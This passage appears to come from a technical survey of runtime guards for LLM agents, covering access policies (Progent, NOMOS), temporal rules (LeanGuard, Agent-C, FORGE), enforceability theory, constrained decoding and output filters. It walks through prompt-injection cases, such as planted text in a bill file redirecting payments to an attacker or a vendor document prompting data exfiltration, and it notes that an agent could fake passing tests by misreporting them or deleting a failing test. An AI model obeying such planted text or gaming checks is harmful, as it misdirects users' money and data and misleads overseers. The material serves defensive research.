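The comparison in the last step has an exact definition. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ permits. A call belongs to $A(P)$ if it meets the conditions of at least one allow rule and of no forbid rule. The new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

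$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and an expansion otherwise. There are far too many possible calls to test one at a time, because an argument can be any piece of text. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can make a logical formula true. The solver looks for a call that $P'$ permits and $P$ refuses. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing.

Suppose the user asks the agent to message whoever organised Friday's meeting. The first policy might permit messages to anyone on the team. Once the agent has found Alice's name in the calendar, the model can narrow the policy by restricting the recipient to her. Adding the email tool would expand the policy, since the solver could find an email that the new policy permits and the old one blocks.

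The set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. Planted text may lead the model to try to add an attacker's account to the policy, but that change would expand the set, so it can't take effect without approval.

This protection depends on the initial policy. If that policy permits payments to anyone, it already permits a payment to the attacker, and the solver won't flag it. Narrowing the policy can also do harm, because planted text might lead the model to remove a tool the task needs, and the user would have no chance to reject the change.

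An organisation can add fixed rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. Progent checks these rules first and applies its task policy only to calls that they neither allow nor forbid, so a model-written policy can't undo the ban.

### What Progent achieved

Progent's developers tested the current version on AgentDojo. gpt-4o, now an old model, ran the agent and wrote the policies. Attack success was 39.9% with no defence and 1.0% with the generated policies. To imitate a careless user, the developers automatically approved every policy expansion, so the solver's check stopped nothing in this test and the reduction came from the policies gpt-4o wrote.

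Most of the protection came from the first policy. When the developers kept it fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate was 2.5%. Allowing updates lowered the rate to 1.0% and let the agent complete more tasks. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a user who wanted to review them would see few requests.

Attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. The developers assumed a careful reviewer who would never permit payments without restricting the recipient and would reject any expansion that added an attacker's address. A real user may not recognise such an address, especially if it appears in a document that looks genuine.

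According to *NOMOS*, the previous version of Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0% with policies written entirely by hand. That version's generated policies reduced benign utility from 79.4% to 76.3%. The current Progent paper reports that on a second test, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with generated policies and to 0% with hand-written ones. Most of the attacks that got past the generated policies used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. A person who already knows which tools to trust can write a better rule than a model that has only the descriptions.

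Progent's AgentDojo results leave out two attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but real hotel. The developers considered these out of scope because an agent allowed to book hotels needs no extra access to book the wrong one.

The developers also tested generated policies against attacks aimed at the policy updates themselves. One attack added an instruction for the model to permit the tools the attacker needed. These attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly, even when every policy expansion was approved.

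### Policies from the request and policies from a document

Progent takes its rules mainly from the user's request. *NOMOS* instead presents a system that applies one set of rules, based on an organisation's written policy, to every request. A model helps turn the policy into rules before the agent starts work.

AgentDojo's bank has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one page of their own. It became three rules:

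- The agent may send money only to someone the user has named or who already appears in the account's transaction history.
- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- It may not change anything unless the user's own messages ask for a change.

They then ran Progent and their own system on the same banking tasks, using the same attack and 26-billion-parameter open model. Each defence faced 288 attacks and 48 runs without an attack (three for each of 16 tasks). They also tested a tool filter, a simpler defence in which a model picks the tools for each task and removes the rest, but does not restrict the arguments of the tools it keeps.

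| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| *NOMOS*, fixed rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The fixed rules look better in every column, but the evidence on benign utility is weak. Their 8.3-point lead over Progent is not significant (95% interval −4.2 to +25.0). They also lose 8.3 points compared with no defence, and that interval includes zero too. Progent's loss of 16.7 points is significant, as is the fixed rules' 15.3-point lead in utility under attack.

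The researchers who ran this comparison also built one of the two systems. They could reproduce only Progent's automatic mode, because its public code includes no hand-written policies, and they used a much smaller model than gpt-4o to write the policies. That may explain why Progent lost far more useful work here than in its developers' tests, though those tests covered all four AgentDojo settings and this comparison covered only banking. The researchers also revised their own banking policy after seeing an earlier version block legitimate tasks. They did this without looking at runs under attack, but the 70.8% still partly reflects tuning on the tasks it measures.

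### A bill whose payee the user never names

Of the 16 attacks that got past Progent, nine occurred during a request to pay a bill "like last month", three during a request to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`, and four during refund requests. None of these requests gives the recipient's account number.

In the bill-file task, the model writes the first policy before the agent has opened the file that names the recipient. If the policy allows payments to any recipient, a payment to the attacker passes. If the model instead waits and takes the account number from the opened file, it has to work out which number belongs to the bill, because the attacker has planted instructions containing their own account number in the same file. A solver can detect that a policy has expanded, but it can't determine which account number is genuine.

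The fixed rule stops the attack without using any information about the bill. The gate refuses the payment because the attacker's account is in neither the user's request nor the transaction history. On the four tasks where attacks succeeded under Progent, the agent running with the fixed rules tried to pay the attacker in 37 runs, and the gate refused every time.

It also blocks the genuine payment, because the real payee's account number appears only in the file. The user keeps their money, but the bill goes unpaid. To complete the task safely, the agent would need information from a source the attacker can't write to. For instance, it could ask the user to confirm the account number. AgentDojo gives the user only one message per task, so it can't test user confirmation.

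Relying on the transaction history still allows unrequested payments to anyone already in it. The agent sent such a payment in 8 of the 288 attacks against the fixed rules. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments came to $41,250. AgentDojo didn't count any of these as successful attacks because the money never reached the attacker, but the user would probably still think the defence had failed. An attacker might also get into the history by first sending the user a small payment, though AgentDojo's attackers can't do this.

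A rule based on names the user has given reduces utility much more where agents routinely act on what they read. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, similar rules stopped all the attacks but reduced benign utility from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many legitimate tasks in that setting involve opening a link or messaging a channel found in someone's post, and the attacks work the same way. A policy written from the user's request might do better on such tasks, but *NOMOS* compares the two approaches only on banking.

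A fixed rule seems the safer starting point for payments, because the list of acceptable recipients changes slowly and a wrong transfer is hard to reverse. Rules generated from each request suit work that varies more between tasks. An organisation can use both, with a fixed rule on who may receive money and generated rules for everything else.

### Policy layers in existing software

Developers can already get access policies as ready-made software. One example is Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which the company described in April 2026 and has released as a public preview. The toolkit sits between an agent and servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The protocol has no built-in check on whether a particular agent may make a particular call.

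According to Microsoft, the toolkit checks every call against written rules, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent reads them, inspects what the tools return, and logs each attempted call and decision. Each agent has a cryptographic identity and a trust score, which falls when the agent violates a policy.

These functions are documented, but Microsoft's announcement contains little evidence of their effect. It reports that checking a call against typical rules took less than a millisecond in internal tests. It also gives a violation rate of 26.67% from a test with 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts, but the agents in that test were constrained only by safety instructions in their prompts. That result supports having some check outside the model, but the announcement doesn't report how many violations the toolkit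 stops or how often it blocks legitimate calls.

Microsoft also states that the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten risks on a list by OWASP, a software-security organisation, and partly covers the other three. This assessment only compares the toolkit's features with the list's headings, so a team choosing the toolkit would still need to test it by running its own tasks with and without the rules.

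In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a second open-source layer, for agents that work with files and commands on a user's own computer. The model proposes an action, and the application that contains the agent decides whether to authorise it. The application can set permission modes, ask the user to confirm risky actions and keep a record that a developer can replay after something goes wrong. Jin and colleagues compare the layer with other agent software by features, not task performance, and state that it provides no formal safety guarantees.

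Any such layer protects only the calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tool servers, so a user can add it without changing the agent's code. However, calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy, so a policy that forbids deleting files would not block a built-in delete command. Developers with access to the agent's code can cover those tools by placing the check there.

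Microsoft's toolkit also checks each call separately. It doesn't yet detect harmful sequences of individually permitted calls, such as reading a confidential email and then messaging its contents to an approved contact.

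## Constraints on the order and history of actions

Checking each call separately also misses several other common failures:

- The agent changes a booking without having looked it up.
- The agent opens an order before establishing who the customer is.
- The customer approves one refund and the agent issues it twice.
- The agent emails a report to an address that came from an untrusted document, not from the user.

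In each case, the same call with the same arguments would be fine after a different series of events. Sometimes the database has enough information to tell the two situations apart, for instance if it lists past refunds. But few booking systems store which records the agent has read or what the customer agreed to in the chat. The harness therefore has to keep its own history of the run and check the constraint against it.

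### Previous, once and since

LeanGuard, the checker that Sankar and colleagues built, has three operators for rules about the past. Number the events in the history from 1 to n, and let p and q be properties that are true or false of each event. At event i, the operators mean the following:

| Operator | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS p | p held at the event just before this one | $i > 1 \land p(i-1)$ |
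| ONCE p | p held at this event or an earlier one | $\exists j \le i:\ p(j)$ |
| p SINCE q | q held at some event, and p has held at every event after it | $\exists j \le i:\ q(j) \land \forall k\,(j < k \le i \Rightarrow p(k))$ |

A shop could use two of them to stop the double refund:

$$\text{allow refund} \iff \text{ONCE}(\text{authenticated}) \;\land\; \big(\lnot\text{refund}\ \text{SINCE}\ \text{approved}\big)$$

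The customer must have authenticated at some point, and the agent must have issued no refund since the customer last approved one. Here is the rule over a history of five events, with the verdict on a refund proposed right after each:

| Event | ONCE(authenticated) | ¬refund SINCE approved | Refund proposed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer authenticates | true | false | refused |
| 2. Agent reads the order | true | false | refused |
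| 3. Customer approves an $80 refund | true | true | allowed |
| 4. Agent issues the refund | true | false | refused |
| 5. Agent reads the order again | true | false | refused |

After event 5, the only approval is event 3, so the condition is true only if neither event 4 nor event 5 is a refund. Event 4 is a refund, so the condition is false.

The simpler rule ONCE(approved) would allow the second refund because it stays true after event 3. Requiring the approval to be the most recent event would block the second refund, but it would also block the first if the agent reread the order between the approval and the refund.

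The rule also needs a scope, or an approval for one order would allow a refund on another. LeanGuard can restrict an operator to events that share a customer, a conversation or a resource, and to a time window. It ties each approval to the exact action, arguments and state of the record, so approval of an $80 refund doesn't cover an $800 one.

Timeouts are a further complication. Suppose the refund goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. A harness that records only confirmed refunds would not record event 4, and the agent's retry would pay the customer twice. LeanGuard writes a reservation into the history before the tool runs and keeps it while the outcome is unknown. If the refund did fail, however, the customer has to wait until someone resolves the case.

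### LeanGuard's admission rule

A LeanGuard policy contains permits, which authorise a class of calls, requirements, which must hold whenever they apply, and prohibitions. It combines them as follows:

$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in P} p(c)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{r \in R} r(c)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{f \in F} \lnot f(c)\ \land\ \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

Here c is the context of the decision, which consists of the proposed call, facts from the live database, and the history. P, R and F are the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call. At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no prohibition may hold, and the evaluation must finish without an error.

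In one of Sankar and colleagues' examples, a customer is exchanging an item, and an instruction planted in a tool's output gets the agent to try to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard rejects the call because, although it satisfies the permit for exchanges, it fails two requirements: the customer hasn't confirmed this exchange, and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and LeanGuard allows the corrected call.

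The error condition matters because rules can contain negations. Suppose a rule requires that an order has *not* already been refunded, and the refund field is missing from the record. An evaluator without this condition could treat "refunded" as false and allow the action. LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error and refuses the action, so it is fail-closed, unlike Reddy and colleagues' gates.

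### What the proof covers

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of the policy language separately, in temporal logic, and proved that their evaluator agrees with that definition for every possible history. So any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as written. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so they add no delay to individual calls.

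This excludes one kind of bug, such as an evaluator that mishandles SINCE when the history is short. Everything else about the system rests on assumptions:

- The rules express what the written policy means. A language model drafted them and the researchers corrected them by hand.
- The software that reads the database reports it accurately.
- Every call that matters passes through LeanGuard.
- The approvals in the history are real. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for a confirmation screen, and it sometimes got the approval wrong, for instance by losing the customer's limit on payment.

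These assumptions seem more likely to fail than the evaluator. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate failed because its rule was wrong, and an evaluator proved correct would have enforced that rule just as consistently.

### LeanGuard on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom domains and ran five Qwen models once on each of 278 tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. Seventeen of these calls broke a rule about the order or history of actions. The true number is probably higher, since they couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had confirmed each change.

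With LeanGuard, the agents executed no calls that broke the rules, because the harness runs only calls that the rules allow. Success on legitimate tasks was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with LeanGuard when each refusal came with an explanation. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The average includes a loss in retail, where success fell by 7.9 points, while it rose by about 2.5 points in both airline and telecom. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-4B four more times on the benchmark's official test tasks, its success in retail fell by 11.9 points. One possible cause is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's own policy. The rule stopped 158 calls, but Sankar and colleagues didn't run a test without that rule, so this explanation is a guess.

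The agents solved 25 fewer tasks with LeanGuard, which prevented forbidden changes in roughly as many runs. If the drop in solved tasks is real, LeanGuard is worth using only where a forbidden change does more harm than a failed task.

The same experiment gives some evidence that history rules catch forbidden calls that an access policy misses. With Progent, using policies that a Qwen model generated, forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of runs, compared with 2.0% without any guard. The comparison favours LeanGuard because LeanGuard's rules define which calls are forbidden. Still, 23 of the 41 forbidden calls that Progent let through broke rules about order or history, which a policy that checks only a call's name and arguments can't express.

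Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the runs against the full written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that nobody had turned into rules, such as a limit on the total extra data a phone customer may get.

### Agent-C: checking order while the model writes

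LeanGuard waits for a complete call. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, can check the call as the model generates it. A simplified version of its authentication rule is:

```
before  get_order_details(order)
require find_user_id_by_email(email)
where   the lookup found a user
  and   that user owns the order
```

If a model tries to open an order first, Agent-C handles the call in these steps:

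1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, and code checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Code fetches any records that the rules mention, such as the order's owner.
3. Code adds the call to the history, and an SMT solver works out whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the call executes. If not, Agent-C discards the generated text back to the start of the tool's name, and the model tries again.
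5. After a set number of failures, the agent receives an error message.

To go back partway through a call, Agent-C needs the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word), which commercial providers don't fully expose. With their models, it has to prompt again from the beginning. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. In retail tasks, going back partway wasted 18 tokens each time the harness invoked the agent, while prompting again wasted 257. The agent completed 42.1% of these tasks with going back partway and 36.5% with prompting again.

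They tested Agent-C on the older τ-bench. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed while obeying the policy:

| Agent | Retail, no guard | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no guard | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the policy. Qwen3-32B's large gains partly reflect how the researchers scored the runs. They counted a run as a failure if the agent served the customer correctly but skipped authentication, and without a guard only 37.7% of Qwen3-32B's retail runs followed the policy. So the table doesn't show how many more customers got what they asked for. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did better with AgentSpec rules (38.7%) than with Agent-C.

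The evidence that Agent-C helps stronger models comes more from tests with hostile customers. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as details of another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks with the policy in its prompt, and in none with Agent-C. Both commercial models are now old, and 17 tasks is a small test. For Qwen3-32B, the checks and retries increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

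### Where the data came from

Detecting the fourth failure, the email to an address from an untrusted document, requires knowing whether the document influenced the email. The order of events alone can't show this, because another agent may have read the document a minute earlier without any effect on the email. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records these dependencies in a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, with an edge to every later event that may depend on it.

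Their main example is a user who asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent opens the document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address.
2. The agent opens a confidential internal file.
3. The agent proposes an email to the outside address.

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In slightly more readable form, they are:

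```
Tainted(e)   if UntrustedInput(e)
Tainted(e)   if DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d)
HasSecret(e) if SensitiveInput(e)
HasSecret(e) if DependsOn(e, d) and HasSecret(d)
Deny(a)      if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)
```

The vendor's document is untrusted and the internal file is sensitive. The second and fourth rules pass those labels along the edges of the graph, through any number of intermediate steps, until both reach the email. The last rule then blocks the email. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would have only the untrusted label and would be sent.

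In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent instructed in its prompt not to leak data sent the secret in all five attacks, while an agent with these rules sent it in none. Both completed the harmless task every time.

Nobody can observe which parts of the context a language model used, so FORGE assumes that each message depends on all of it. Once the agent has read both files, it can't email anyone outside the organisation, even with a harmless message. This caution prevents a lot of useful work. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE's provenance rules to a prompt that repeats the user's request reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but benign utility fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a stricter information-flow policy, benign utility was only 33.2%.

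One way to reduce the loss is to keep untrusted text out of the main agent's context. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent in two. An agent with restricted tools reads the untrusted data, while the trusted agent sees only an identifier for it, which it can pass along. A separate check applies if untrusted data is about to reach a sensitive tool. On AgentDojo, this stopped all the attacks, and the share of tasks that agents completed securely rose from 27.8% to 55.7%. Kim and colleagues used a different measure and different models from Palumbo and colleagues, so the results don't show which approach loses less.

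History rules can also increase task success. Palumbo and colleagues also wrote FORGE rules for τ²-bench, including one that blocks booking checked bags unless the customer has asked for them. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. These models are much stronger than most of the ones Sankar and colleagues tested, so capable agents can evidently still benefit from such rules.

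### What a monitor cannot enforce

All these systems watch a run and refuse certain steps. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. One of its example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this policy needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and then rejects any attempt to send.

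Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Let P be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ₁..ᵢ its first i steps. P is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{1..i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

For a constraint to be enforceable, every run that violates it must become unacceptable at some step i, after which no continuation τ can make the run acceptable again. A rule against double refunds meets this condition because the run becomes unacceptable when the second payment goes out. Rules about who may do what given past events also meet it, and Basin (2012) lists them among the enforceable classes.

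A runtime monitor can't enforce the rule "the agent eventually pays the refund it promised." However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay on the next step, so no single step violates the rule. The same limit applies if the monitor refuses a call and lets the agent continue. Schneider's analysis covers monitors that stop the program, but he notes that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one makes no material difference.

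A requirement to pay becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. "The agent pays within ten minutes" is definitely violated once ten minutes have passed without payment. But the monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the agent doesn't make the payment. To guarantee the payment, the harness would have to make it itself. Software that can insert actions as well as refuse them can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class.

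Schneider also explains why provenance rules block so much. Whether secret data influenced an email depends on what the email would have contained if the secret had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that took place. It therefore can't enforce the exact rule "no secret influences this email". It can enforce a stricter rule that implies it, such as FORGE's, but the stricter rule will also block some harmless emails. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every action satisfies every safety property but blocks all harmless emails too.

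### Turning an omission into a condition on finishing

Suppose a coding agent keeps handing in changes without running the tests. "The agent eventually runs the tests" is beyond a monitor that can only refuse. "The agent never finishes with untested changes" is a safety property, and the operators above can express it:

$$\text{allow finish} \iff \lnot\text{ONCE}(\text{edit})\ \lor\ \big(\lnot\text{edit}\ \text{SINCE}\ \text{tests passed}\big)$$

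The agent may finish if it has edited nothing, or if it has made no edits since the tests last passed. If it edits the code, passes the tests and then changes another line, the harness blocks it from finishing until the tests pass again. The first condition lets the agent finish without running the tests when the user only asked a question about the code.

For this to work, the harness must be able to intercept the agent's attempt to finish. Many agents finish by writing a message without a tool call, so the harness must treat that message as a proposed action. Similarly, when the model tries to end the run, Agent-C adds an end marker to the history and repeats its check. Under a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C lets the agent open a file, since the agent may still close it later. If the file is still open when the model tries to end the run, the run ends with an error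 status. Kamath and colleagues' guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

If an agent skips a required action, a constraint can also block the later step that would make the omission harmful. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a coding assistant must run a security scan before it can push code to a shared repository. This protects the repository even if the agent crashes or the user closes the window, because unscanned code stays on the user's machine.

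Neither version ensures that the tests or the scan ever run. The harness will keep refusing an agent that can't get the tests to pass until the agent runs out of time, so the harness needs a limit on attempts and a person to hand the work to. The "tests passed" event should come from the test program's result on a fixed set of tests. Otherwise, the agent could meet the condition without fixing anything, either by saying the tests passed or by deleting a failing test.

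The conversion works less well when someone else decides when the run ends. A shop could forbid its agent from closing a conversation while an approved refund is unpaid, but the customer can leave at any time. The shop would need a separate process that looks for unpaid refunds afterwards.

It also depends on whether the harness can determine what the agent still has to do. Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated projects in which a user asks for the steps of a plan out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. Qwen3-235B handled 38% of these projects without an error when it had only the conversation, and 98% when the harness also gave it each step's status and rejected steps that were blocked, cancelled or already done. A trivial program that attempted every step the user mentioned did about as well when the harness rejected steps in the same way. The user named each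 step at the right moment, so the agent never had to remember to act without a prompt.

However, on PM-Bench, which tests whether the agent can recognise from free text when an action is due, simply showing the agent its list of tasks worked at least as well as the gate. For a 35-billion-parameter agent, enforcing a model's judgement of whether an action was due gave a lower success rate than providing the conversation alone.

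## Constraints on outputs

Gates, access policies and history rules check tool calls, but an agent can do harm without calling a tool. It can tell a customer that a refundable fare is non-refundable, misstate a bill, or include someone else's account number in its reply.

Sankar and colleagues' DTap tests of LeanGuard include customer-service and travel attacks whose success depends only on what the agent writes. These attacks succeeded in 188 of 459 episodes (41.0%) without LeanGuard and in 130 of 430 (30.2%) with it. LeanGuard doesn't read replies, so the drop probably comes from refused tool calls that changed the rest of the conversation. The runs with LeanGuard include 29 fewer episodes, but even if all 29 had been successful attacks, the rate would have been only 34.6%.

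The limit is clearest in DTap's medical setting. Three of its eight kinds of attack need a tool call, such as ordering an unnecessary test. LeanGuard cut the success rates of direct attacks of these kinds from 41–61% to zero. The other five kinds, which include manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring an allergy, still succeeded in 21–37% of episodes. Across all of DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, and the agent made no tool call that changed anything in any of them.

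Some of these harms are easier to check for than others. Code can compare an amount in a reply with the billing record, but recognising a false claim about the refund policy takes a model that can interpret the sentence. Developers can restrict what the model can write, classify the text as it streams to the reader, or check it once it is finished.

### Restricting the form as the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Grammar-constrained decoding changes that distribution. The developer supplies a grammar, a formal description of the permitted text, which software often derives from a list of the output's fields and their allowed values (a schema). Before each token, code works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and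 rescales the rest:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \ \text{ for } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose an airline's agent is filling in the cabin for a new booking, and the schema allows `basic_economy`, `economy` and `business`. The customer has asked for first class, which this airline doesn't sell. The next token might have these probabilities:

| Next token | Before | Allowed? | After |
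|---|---|---|---|
| `first` | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| `business` | 0.30 | yes | 0.60 |
| `economy` | 0.15 | yes | 0.30 |
| `basic` | 0.05 | yes | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.50, so each one's probability doubles. The output is certain to fit the schema, but the agent will most likely book business class for a customer who didn't ask for it. Without the grammar, the model would probably have written `first`, the tool would have returned an error, and the agent could have gone back to the customer. The constraint has replaced a visible error with a wrong booking that looks valid. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a value such as `not_available` to the list of allowed values, or by letting the agent reply in ordinary text instead of making the call.

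Checking one token at a time can also distort the choice between valid answers. Suppose a refund can go only to `card_17` or `gift_42`. The model starts with `card` with probability 0.9, but then almost always continues with `_99`, a card that isn't on the account, and continues with `_17` with probability only 0.01. It starts with `gift` with probability 0.1 and then continues with `_42` with probability 0.9. The full answer `gift_42` is therefore ten times as probable as `card_17` (0.09 against 0.009). But constrained decoding produces `card_17` in 90% of cases, because `card` is a valid start and the grammar rules out `_99` only after the model has chosen `card`.

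The benefit can still be large for models that often get the format wrong. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, tested their decoding engine on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with four Llama models, all now old:

| Model | Valid form, no grammar | Correct call, no grammar | Valid form, grammar | Correct call, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 100% | 32.8% |
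| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 100% | 86.4% |

Even when every call was in valid form, 14% to 67% were wrong. Most of the gain came from calls that would otherwise have been too malformed to execute. A current model that already writes valid calls would gain much less.

The same figures give a rough idea of whether the grammar makes the content worse. Assuming every correct call also has a valid form, about 89% of the 8B model's valid calls were correct without the grammar and 81% with it. The share fell from 81% to 78% for the 3B model and from 88% to 86% for the 70B model. The grammar may have pushed some calls towards wrong values, or the calls it made valid may have been harder ones that the models were more likely to get wrong anyway. The test can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't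 cover long reasoning or free-text answers.

Until recently, the main practical objection was speed, because the engine has to sort the whole vocabulary into allowed and forbidden tokens at every step. *XGrammar* (Dong, 2024) reduced this work by sorting most tokens in advance, leaving only those whose validity depends on earlier text to be checked during generation. But this preparation takes time, and agents often need a new grammar for each request because their tools change. When Li and colleagues gave each of 100 requests a random set of 100 tools, no request could reuse an earlier request's whole grammar, although about 80% of the parts had appeared before.

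XGrammar-2 therefore stores the parts and prepares new ones only when the model reaches them. On a set of realistic tool calls, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the older engine. Whole responses took at most 6% longer than with no grammar. The engine also lets the model reason and talk to the customer freely until it produces the opening of a tool call, and then applies that tool's grammar until the call ends.

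The developers made these measurements themselves. They also report that, with a rival engine, one small model produced empty outputs and another drifted out of English. The serving software may have used the engine incorrectly, but these failures are a reason to test the quality of answers as well as their validity before enabling a grammar.

A grammar can enforce a policy if the harness builds the policy into the list of allowed values. For a cancellation, the harness could look up the customer's bookings and list only the eligible ones, so that the model can't write any other reservation number. This needs the same database lookup as the cancellation gate, and it can't stop the agent from cancelling the wrong one of two eligible bookings. More simply, the grammar can leave out tools that the agent shouldn't call. In LeanGuard's tests, this would have stopped the telecom agents from writing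 calls that operate the customer's own phone.

### Checking and redacting finished text

Most replies to customers have no fixed form for a grammar to enforce. An output filter can check them between the moment the model finishes and the moment the customer sees the text. Suppose a shop's policy is that replies must never contain a full account number, and that account numbers have ten digits. The simplest filter replaces every ten-digit number:

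```
def redact(reply):
    return re.sub(r"\b\d{10}\b", "[number removed]", reply)
```

Here is what it does with three replies:

| The agent's reply | What the customer sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Your refund went to account 4415209388. | Your refund went to account [number removed]. | correct catch |
| Your refund went to account 4415 2093 88. | Your refund went to account 4415 2093 88. | miss |
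| Your parcel's tracking number is 7302216645. | Your parcel's tracking number is [number removed]. | false block |

The filter misses the second number because the agent copied it from a record that prints account numbers in groups separated by spaces. It removes the third, a tracking number, because that also has ten digits, so the customer can no longer trace the parcel. Allowing spaces in the pattern would catch the second number, but it would also catch more phone and order numbers.

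A better filter uses what the harness already knows. If the harness keeps a list of the account numbers the agent has read during the conversation, the filter can look for those numbers and nothing else:

```
def redact(reply, account_numbers):
    for number in account_numbers:
        pattern = "[ -]?".join(number)     # allows a space or hyphen between digits
        reply = re.sub(pattern, "[account ending " + number[-4:] + "]", reply)
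    return reply
```

This version handles all three replies correctly, and the customer can still tell which account received the refund. But it misses any account number that reached the agent outside the fields the harness tracks, such as one in a scanned letter. It would also remove the shop's own account number from a reply to a customer who needs to pay a bill, unless the shop leaves its own accounts off the list. Running both versions over a few thousand past replies and reading every change would show which errors occur in practice.

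The harness should put the redacted reply into the conversation history, or the agent will act as if the customer has read the number. It should also apply the filter to the text arguments of tools that send email or messages, since that text isn't part of the reply.

The same approach works for misstated bills. A filter could check every amount of money in a reply against the customer's records and hold the reply back if any amount is missing from them. It would wrongly block replies that correctly add two charges together, so it would need a rule for totals.

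Pattern matching can't identify an abusive message or a false claim about a refund policy. In 2023, NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for writing checks on a chatbot's inputs, dialogue and outputs. Some of these checks call a language model. That same year, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe according to a written list of hazards. Later classifiers read the response alongside the user's request as the model writes it, and save computing power by sending only suspicious text to a large model. Developers also use such guard models to judge tool calls.

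### Classifying text as it streams

A filter for finished text has to hold back the whole reply until it is complete. This delay is noticeable to users of a chat service, who are used to seeing words as the model produces them. A streaming classifier scores the text every few tokens and stops the response when the score gets too high. It has to act on an incomplete reply, and it can't take back words the user has already read.

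The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed, generates training examples from it and trains classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

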